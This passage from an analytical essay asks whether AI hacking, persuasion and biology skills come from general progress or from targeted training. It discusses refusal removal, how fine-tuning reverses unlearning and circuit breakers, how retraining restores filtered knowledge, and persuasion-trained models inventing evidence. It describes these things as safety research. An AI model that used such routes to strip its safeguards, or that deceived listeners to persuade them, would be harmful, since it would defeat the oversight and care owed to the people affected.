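Other tests found less improvement in hacking. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges, and a rise from 87 to 90 percent on a test of attacking web applications. OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, because it was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three main tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached that level. In its *Model Evaluation*, the security company Irregular found the new model "materially similar" to its predecessors, and the new model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular ran the older models with different agent software, which makes the comparison less exact.

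OpenAI's first round of direct training therefore made little visible difference. This doesn't show that such training is weak, because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much training it did, and a model trained to find flaws may not get much better at carrying out whole attacks.

Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and its scores for three OpenAI models show that hacking skills don't all improve together:

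| Type of short task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

Models apparently did not get better at avoiding detection, as they should have if general ability raised every hacking skill. Programmers spend much of their time looking for flaws but rarely need to hide from a security team, so avoiding detection may share less with ordinary coding. Security customers also have more reason to pay for models that find flaws than for models that hide. Irregular may have changed the tasks between the two evaluations, which would make the figures for GPT-5.3-Codex less comparable with the others. Still, the flat scores between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from a single comparison, and they are a reason not to treat "hacking" as one capability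 that arrives all at once.

OpenAI has published less about how Astra got its skill. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reported significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not specify in either announcement whether Astra had practiced security tasks during training. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Without an account of what changed in the training, that small gain doesn't help decide between the explanations either.

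### Evidence that could decide the question

The most direct test would be for a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to post-train two copies of the same pretrained model, one as usual and one without any security tasks. If both copies wrote exploits equally well, the skill would be a side effect of the rest of the training. If the second copy were only as good as Opus 4.6, the security tasks would have caused the jump. The test would be expensive for a frontier model, but a developer could run it on a smaller one.

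It would also help if the developer published a description of the training tasks, including those not labeled as hacking. Useful details would include how many coding tasks involved fixing security flaws and how the model scored on attacks before and after each training stage. A statement that the developer did not "explicitly" train for attacks doesn't provide those details.

Comparing models from different companies helps answer this question only if the models are equally good at programming. On a set of multi-stage attack scenarios for which Epoch AI collected scores, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2 percent of the time and its Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. If either of those two matched the Claude models at long programming tasks, its failure would be evidence that hacking skill is not purely a side effect of coding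 progress. If both were worse at programming, we would expect them to fail even if hacking skill were purely a side effect.

Outside researchers could run a smaller experiment with open-weight models. They would give security training to one copy of a weak coding model and one copy of a strong one, and leave a second copy of each untrained. It would support the side-effect explanation if the strong model could hack without the training. If the weak model caught up with the strong one after training, the training would matter more than general ability. AISLE's claim about small models doesn't settle this, because those models only had to recognize flaws, which is much easier than exploiting them.

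The experiment could also find that security training helps the strong model a great deal and the weak one hardly at all.

### How coding skill could make hacking cheap to train

In that case, both explanations would be partly right, because hacking skill would require both general coding skill and a fairly small amount of targeted training.

The reason is that reinforcement learning builds on successful attempts, so it has little to work with when every attempt fails. Suppose a developer lets a model try each hacking exercise 64 times. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent of the exercises will produce even one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, about 27 percent will, and at once in 50 attempts the figure is about 73 percent. (These figures assume that all the exercises are equally hard and that the attempts are independent.)

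A developer would therefore have to supply many worked examples before training a weak coding model this way, but could skip most of that work with a strong one. Opus 4.6, which produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, was roughly at the level where this kind of training starts to become practical. A scoring program like the one in ExploitBench could make the training easier still by giving a model partial credit for reaching an intermediate stage. Anthropic would have faced few obstacles to using Opus 4.6 or its successor in this way, though none of this shows that it did.

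This middle position fits the public record better than either extreme. OpenAI's early jumps apparently came without direct training to find flaws, while later models may have needed some practice to attack well-protected systems. The middle position also explains why the argument from uneven gains is hard to settle, because a sharp rise in exploit-writing could come from brief training that would have achieved almost nothing a year earlier.

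It is still unclear how much of the last stage, exploiting hardened systems, comes from general coding progress alone. If models still need some targeted training for it, a careful developer could leave that training out. But the extra work would be small and would shrink as coding skill improved, so other developers could easily add it, which would also help them catch up with Mythos Preview.

Developers have commercial reasons to train models in hacking skills. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model fine-tuned for defensive security. Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer requests from verified security professionals and can look for malware and flaws in a finished program without the source code. Security teams were already asking for these skills,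 so OpenAI had a reason to train them even if it did not want an attack tool.

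## How much does deliberate training add to a dangerous skill?

Outsiders can't tell how much of a model's hacking skill came from general progress and how much from security training. Political persuasion is easier to study because Hackenburg and colleagues varied model size and the amount of persuasion training, and measured the results on the same scale.

### Model size and persuasion training in the same experiments

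The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, in percentage points.

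To measure the effect of size, the researchers trained open models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that the models would differ in little else. Among these models, ten times as much computing power in pretraining added 1.83 points of persuasion. When the researchers also included models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the figure was 1.59.

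They then tried several ways to make the models more persuasive. Fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. It worked much better to generate at least 12 drafts of each reply and use a reward model, a second model that predicts shifts in opinion, to choose one.

| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 to 1.83 |
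| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (frontier models) | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |

The small gain from personalization is surprising, given how much people worry about it. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also describes mixed results for political messages tailored to the individual.

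If ten times more computing power adds *b* points, then a gain of *g* points from the reward model is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 10^(*g*/*b*). The 2.32-point gain on open models is equivalent to about 19 times more computing power with the slope of 1.83, and about 29 times with the slope of 1.59. These estimates are rough because a small error in the slope produces a large error in the factor. The ends of the researchers' 95 percent intervals for the two slopes give factors from about 11 to 150.

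The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to about 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times more computing power to pretrain. This roughly matches the slopes, which predict that a 50-fold increase in computing power would add about 3 points.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones. This is true of the system his team built, but that system also used a reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, to score the small model's replies. A laptop could run the 8-billion-weight small model but not the reward model, and it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a small reward model.

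The reward model also left the small model's weights unchanged. It only picked from replies the small model could already write, so much of the added persuasiveness was ability the small model had but did not use reliably.

Most of the extra work was collecting data. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations with real people, or about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each. Hackenburg's team paid participants £12 an hour in a later study. At that rate, the conversations alone would cost about £100,000, which is a lot for an individual but not for a national political campaign.

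### Why frontier models gained less

The same method barely helped the companies' own models. It made no difference in one round of tests and added 0.80 points in the next, for an average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily post-trained models give more consistent answers, so using a reward model to choose among their drafts makes little difference.

Alternatively, the companies' general post-training may have already taught the models most of what the reward model selects for. In that case, there may be little persuasiveness left to gain. If the problem was instead that the drafts were too similar, a method that changes the model's weights might still add a lot. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers could only choose among the closed models' replies.

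The frontier gain can't be usefully converted into computing power either, because the result depends too heavily on which slope is used. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, ten times as much computing power added only 0.32 points, and the true figure could easily be zero. At that slope, a gain of 0.63 points would take about 90 times as much computing power, compared with 2.5 times as much at the slope of 1.59.

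The largest difference between similar models was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe that both used the same amount of computing power in pretraining. This gain was larger than any the researchers got by training for persuasion. They concluded that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training than from scale. But OpenAI has many reasons to change how a chatbot talks, and outsiders don't know what it changed here. If OpenAI only wanted a more helpful assistant, the gain in persuasion was a side effect.

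Learning to give full, detailed answers could plausibly make a chatbot more persuasive, because it will also make more claims when someone asks it to argue. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model must have selected for other qualities as well, because it added only about one claim per conversation to the open models.

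### Frontier models with only a prompt

More recent experiments make persuasion look more like a side effect of general progress than it did in 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with no persuasion training, only a prompt telling them to supply information. In the first two studies, the models moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. In 2025, the best combinations of model, prompt and training had reached 15.9 points, on a different set of issues.

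The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win cash bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points. Forty-three of them returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

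If persuading strangers by text better than the best available humans counts as dangerous, then general models have reached that level with no extra work beyond writing a prompt. That doesn't mean they can change a country's politics. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Even the information prompt may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and two American policy issues. Overall, the information prompt had no advantage over a plain request to persuade. It made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but cut GPT-5's persuasive effect almost in half.

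Chen and colleagues found that AI models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, and they credit recent gains in general capability. Their study can't establish that cause, because the models differed in training as well as ability. Claude models were consistently the most persuasive and Grok 4 was usually the least, even though Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult general exam. The companies' training choices therefore probably matter too, even if no company was trying to make its models persuasive.

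*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of targeted training. Like the 2025 study, it used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but it got a different result. Of the 835 Americans in the study, 515 read arguments from one of three successively trained versions of the model, and the rest read GPT-4's arguments or a neutral text. Fine-tuning on persuasive texts raised the average change in opinion by 73 percent. Then training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added no measurable improvement.

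This study is weaker evidence than the 2025 experiments. It was much smaller, the researchers had not registered their plan in advance, and GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other research. The comparison model had also just been trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. That may have made it worse at arguing, in which case some of the gain was only a recovery of lost skill. Still, the result suggests that imitating good arguments may sometimes work.

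### Training an open model for biology and hacking

OpenAI ran a different kind of test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed that the attacker had expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

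The researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse and used reinforcement learning to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They compared these versions with the original, other companies' open models and o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model.

The training clearly raised the biology scores, but part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer, which is a change in propensity rather than ability. The trained version still did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and about the same as o3 on an outside group's tests. Other open models were already close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

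Training for hacking had almost no effect. The model's score on professional-level practice challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and it never completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and searching the web rarely helped. Most failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training in working independently, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix those weaknesses.

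OpenAI had an interest in finding its model safe to release, and a determined attacker might collect more data than its researchers did. The result also covers only one model, from 2025. A stronger model that made fewer basic mistakes might gain much more from the same exercises, because it would succeed often enough to learn from them. But for gpt-oss, training aimed at hacking could not make up for a lack of general ability.

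### What makes a skill easy to train for

Targeted training seems to help most when a model can already do the task some of the time. Llama 3.1 8B wrote some persuasive replies and some weak ones, so choosing the better ones helped a lot. The companies' models may have been too consistent for that to work, while gpt-oss failed at network attacks so completely that training had little to build on. A model's average score doesn't show which case applies. Evaluators would learn more by having the model try each task many times and comparing its best attempts with its typical ones.

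The trainer also needs an easy and accurate way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Persuasion lacks the automatic checks that make hacking easy to score. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* that even knowing the outcome of a conversation doesn't show which part of it produced that outcome.

Researchers have tried to get around this by using language models as listeners. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another model as the juror. Before training, a model with 4 billion weights raised the belief of a stubborn juror, who began 10 percent convinced of guilt, by an average of 49 percentage points out of a possible 90. After training, it raised it by 86. An 8-billion-weight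 model improved from 37 to 86.

These gains are far larger than any that Hackenburg's team got with people, but they may not carry over to real listeners. During training, the small prosecutor models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. That evidently worked on the simulated juror, but a real listener might object or check. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-weight model trained on one simulated listener also became more persuasive to other simulated listeners, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. It was still less persuasive than frontier models.

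Feedback can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Someone who wanted to influence votes or donations might therefore gain little from a reward model trained on opinions, and would need to collect data on what people did.

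That kind of data is scarce for persuasion, whereas software to practice hacking on is plentiful. Britain's AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments with expert debaters, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because conversations labeled with their effect on the listener could be used to train persuasive models. Withholding them makes copying the work more expensive but would not stop a group that could pay for tens of thousands of its own conversations.

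## Can a developer leave a dangerous skill out of a general model?

Extra training can strengthen a dangerous skill, as it did for persuasion. Developers can also try to keep a skill out and check whether the model gets worse at anything else. If a model lacked the skill but matched its peers in everything else, the skill would not be an inevitable side effect of reaching that level of general ability. This result wouldn't show that the same is possible for much stronger models, or that other developers would choose to leave the skill out.

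It also matters how hard it is to put the skill back. If someone can do that in an afternoon, giving the model the skill only ever took a little extra work.

### Filtering and unlearning

Developers have two main ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. In pretraining data filtering, they score each document, usually with a small model that recognizes the hazardous subject, and discard those that score above a threshold. They then train a model from scratch on the rest. In unlearning, they take a trained model that has the knowledge and adjust its weights until it does badly on the subject. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity while ordinary text affects it as usual.

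Unlearning takes less compute because it needs no new pretraining run, but it is easier to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that the way models store what they learn makes it hard to remove one capability cleanly. Later training tends to hide the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. More training can remove the wrapper, after which the ability quickly returns.

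*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that very little fine-tuning can reverse unlearning, and that filtering the training data appears to be more robust. Filtering leaves much less of the skill to recover, so anyone who wants it has to teach it to the model, and needs the missing material to do so.

### Language models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by pretraining several language models that differed mainly in their data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 texts on subjects such as dangerous viruses. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and the strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A gentler version used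 a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that Ren and colleagues compared with general ability. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

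On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. Neither method noticeably harmed general knowledge, reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning.

The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much deliberate retraining on hazardous biology as models protected by the best earlier methods. Even training on harmless, unrelated text undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for longer at little extra cost, but they expect that finding good training material would be the greater obstacle.

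A model of this size can therefore be generally competent without knowing much hazardous biology, which is direct evidence against the idea that dangerous skills are an inevitable side effect of general progress. But the models were weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the original questions right, and other open models of the same size were better. The questions also test knowledge of facts related to weapons, which is far less than the ability to make one.

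Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered for a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on data without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the lead over guessing by a third. The researchers found no significant loss in code, prose, mathematics or ordinary science. The unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge to remove, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a frontier model.

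### Genome and protein models without viruses

Evo 2 is a model that learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and other partners. Its training data contained about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, or "letters", from every domain of life. For safety, its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

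A March 2026 update, Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When the developers tried to make it generate proteins from viruses that cause disease, the results were "effectively random". But the model was still useful for designing bacteriophages. After it received extra training on related bacteriophages, researchers tested 285 of its designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

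Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) studied whether later training could give Evo 2 the abilities it lacked in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They retrained one version on the kind of data its developers had left out. That version did somewhat better than chance at a prediction task involving a virus it had never seen, but much worse than a tool built for the task. Excluding the data had made the skill harder to get from Evo 2, although someone who wanted only that prediction would have done better with the specialized tool.

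The developers did not train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so nobody knows exactly how much ability the exclusion removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller models, of 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained on protein sequences that either included or excluded viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The score is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if a model ranked the mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements did.

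| Proteins in the test | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, trained on all data | Same gain, trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

This comes close to measuring how much of a skill is a side effect of general progress. Models trained without viral data still got about 36 percent of the improvement on viral proteins from growing larger alone, and the rest depended on having the data. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 60 percent, and most of the loss came from a single family, the retroviruses. The filtered models lost almost nothing on non-viral proteins.

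Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost of retraining rose with model size but was small even for the largest model. The missing sequences were public, so an outsider would not have had to collect them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with limits on access to the models or the data. Those measures would not help with data that outsiders can't inspect. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological AI, warns that private or state-controlled datasets make it hard to judge what a model can do.

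### Why facts are easier to remove than reasoning

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 safety report that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. A domain such as virology has its own vocabulary and journals, so a filter can find most of the text about it. But a behavior such as insulting people can appear in any kind of text, and a model needs hardly any special knowledge to do it.

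Experiments with offensive text fit this pattern. O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in few documents, but not propensities, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Their hypothesis would explain why filtering out biology worked so much better.

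By the same reasoning, some dangerous capabilities are easier to leave out than others. Some of the knowledge behind biological weapons comes from experiments. Scientists learn how a particular change affects a particular virus by testing it, and a model usually can't predict the result from general biology with much confidence. If only a few hundred papers report such results, a developer can remove them from the training data and lose little else.

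Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming skill. If a developer removed every description of a cyberattack from the training data, the model would still learn from programming manuals how software uses memory, and it might work out an attack from that. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove much of what makes the model good at programming. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss supports this view, since most of that model's failures at hacking had little to do with security.

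None of the experiments described here tested filtering out hacking, so this argument rests only on how the skill works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example.

Hacking and biology differ in degree. Hacking also involves facts, such as the details of known flaws in a particular program, and biology also involves reasoning, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Filtering probably removes a larger share of the danger in biology than it would in hacking, but not all of it, because a filtered model may still be good at that reasoning.

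### Errors in the filter

A filter has to find a small amount of hazardous text in an enormous collection, so even a good one makes many mistakes. Suppose a developer has 500 million documents, of which 1 in 10,000, or 50,000, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones will miss 2,500. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless documents, it will remove about 5 million of them, which is more than 99 percent of everything it removes.

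Models can learn a skill from the small amount of relevant text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from bits of French quoted in some of its English training documents.

A filter that does well on a test set may still fail on real data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. When they added the most accurate one as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than it would have with no filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

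More precise filtering can reduce these errors. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could keep the rest of a news article that contained one medical sentence. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and about the same as them in other subjects.

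When the researchers deliberately made the filter's labels even slightly less accurate, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely suspicious, but that also removes more useful text, and the model needs more computing power to make up for the loss.

### Do larger models overcome filtering?

Up to the sizes researchers have tested, filtering training data has worked better on larger models, even though a larger model needs fewer examples to learn something. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of the training data and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicted medical text equally well. For their largest model, the unfiltered equivalent needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power when the filter removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 when it removed whole documents. Both effects were weaker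 for smaller models.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering had a growing effect in protein models too. They cite a July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that reports the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

Filtered models can keep improving even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. In the protein experiments, they kept getting better at viral proteins, but more slowly. If a skill becomes dangerous at some fixed level, filtering may therefore delay the skill without preventing it. If developers used five times more computing power each year, they would make up a factor of 30 in about two years and a factor of 7,000 in about five and a half. The delay could be longer if the factor keeps growing with model size, or shorter if better training methods let models learn more from the same data.

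The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights. The largest open model in Hackenburg's persuasion study had 405 billion, and we can only guess how filtering would affect a model of that size.

Some models may also use related material to work out part of what was left out of their training data. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of genetic sequences on tasks such as identifying a virus's family and the kind of host it infects. Varied training data generally mattered more than size. Yet the largest version of Evo 2 classified viruses well, and so did a model trained on no viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found that extra training on permitted, non-viral data recovered some of a filtered model's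 lost skill with viral mutations.

These results show that removing a subject's data doesn't reduce a model's ability in that subject to zero. They don't show that a model could rederive a weapon, because classifying a virus is far easier than designing one. Isolated experimental results should be the hardest to rederive, and general principles the easiest, because a strong model can learn those principles from many other sources.

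### Giving a filtered model the missing facts

A model that doesn't remember hazardous facts may still provide them to a user if it can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well because filtering had left their reading ability intact. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the passages.

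O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a hazardous document could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for simple facts than for technical papers. A novice may find a virology paper but not understand it, and general models are good at explaining difficult papers.

Another reply is that a model that has to look things up is easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford point out that it would need to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, which would give automatic monitors more text to check for misuse. This helps only when a company runs the model on its own computers, because people who download the weights can run it without a monitor.

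### What filtering costs

Filtering weakens a model most in the subjects closest to the dangerous skill. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly weakened their model in ordinary chemistry and biology. Black and colleagues note that a model that understands viruses poorly may be less useful for designing vaccines, which people would need most urgently in a pandemic.

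Developers could partly avoid this drawback by making two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing the filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the capable version by training the filtered one further on the removed material. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer deletes that part from the public version and keeps it for trusted users. In both cases the dangerous capability still exists, but the developer limits who has it.

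Someone else may also build a model with the skill that a general developer leaves out. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a model trained specifically on viral genes and proteins. Its developers had a legitimate scientific reason to build it, and they write that technical and biosafety constraints had limited the use of models such as Evo in virology.

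## Does progress in related fields of AI make a particular dangerous use inevitable?

A developer who keeps a skill out of one model still has no control over the other components of a dangerous use, which other people have usually developed for harmless purposes. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets combines image recognition, satellite navigation, a small computer and a cheap aircraft, and ordinary customers have helped pay for the development of all four.

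The work that remains once the components exist is the *W* of the earlier sections, measured for a whole application instead of one model's skill. It includes getting the components to work together and collecting specialized data that the general components never had. Some uses also need physical production, and some need know-how that people get only by practicing.

AI reduces these kinds of work by different amounts, which limits how far the total can fall. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the fraction of the original work left is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. If AI makes all the computer work 100 times faster and changes nothing else, a use that was 95 percent computer work takes about 6 percent of the original effort, while one that was 40 percent computer work still takes about 60 percent. The second use would still take 60 percent even if the computer work took no time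 at all.

### Maps of what a dangerous use requires

One way to estimate the remaining work is to map everything a use depends on. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) proposed a method for this in *Artificial Canaries*, first published in 2021. Experts first list what currently prevents some event, such as large-scale manipulation of voters by AI, and turn each obstacle into a milestone. They then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone that has many arrows leading out of it or that every route to the event passes through.

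In the voter example, Cremer and Whittlestone suppose that the main obstacle is conversation, because people stop replying once they realize they are talking to a bot. Experts would then map what a more convincing bot needs. The canary might be sentiment analysis, software that detects emotion in text.

They offered this only as an illustration, but such maps treat milestones as separate problems, and later events showed that general progress can solve several at once. General language models learned to detect emotion, hold a conversation and argue a case at about the same time, because all three help predict text. A regulator who had watched for progress in sentiment analysis would probably have had little warning.

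Cremer and Whittlestone themselves acknowledged that a poorly understood milestone may conceal several smaller ones. They also noted that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and that a good one could speed up dangerous work by showing researchers what to do next. A canary is also useful only if the warning comes some time before the event. The two still preferred an imperfect shared map to the private guesses that experts would otherwise rely on.

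In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use a similar method to study how smaller wars could lead to catastrophes. They identify five factors that recur on several routes to catastrophe, including the spread of AI capabilities to new groups. They warn that treating such routes as independent can mean counting the same cause more than once.

A dangerous use becomes possible only when someone has every component of at least one route to it. If nine of ten components are finished, the use may be close or decades away, depending on which component is missing.

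### Forged voices and faces

Forgery is the dangerous use that requires the least work beyond progress in related fields. A speech synthesizer that can read text aloud in many voices has to represent what someone is saying separately from who is saying it, so imitating a new person requires little more than a recording of them. Similarly, an image generator that can produce a realistic picture of almost anyone needs only some photographs of a particular person to depict them.

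Companies developed these models for audiobooks, translation, illustration and film. A forger has to supply specialized data about the person being imitated, but for many people that data is already online, and the forger doesn't need to make anything physical. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images of people who did not consent. They also report that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

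It would be hard to build a good general speech or image generator that nobody could use for forgery. A company can block requests to imitate real people, but the ability remains in the model.

### Toxic molecules

Drug designers often combine a model that proposes molecules with another that predicts how toxic each one would be, so that the search avoids poisons. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues changed one such system to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, the system generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

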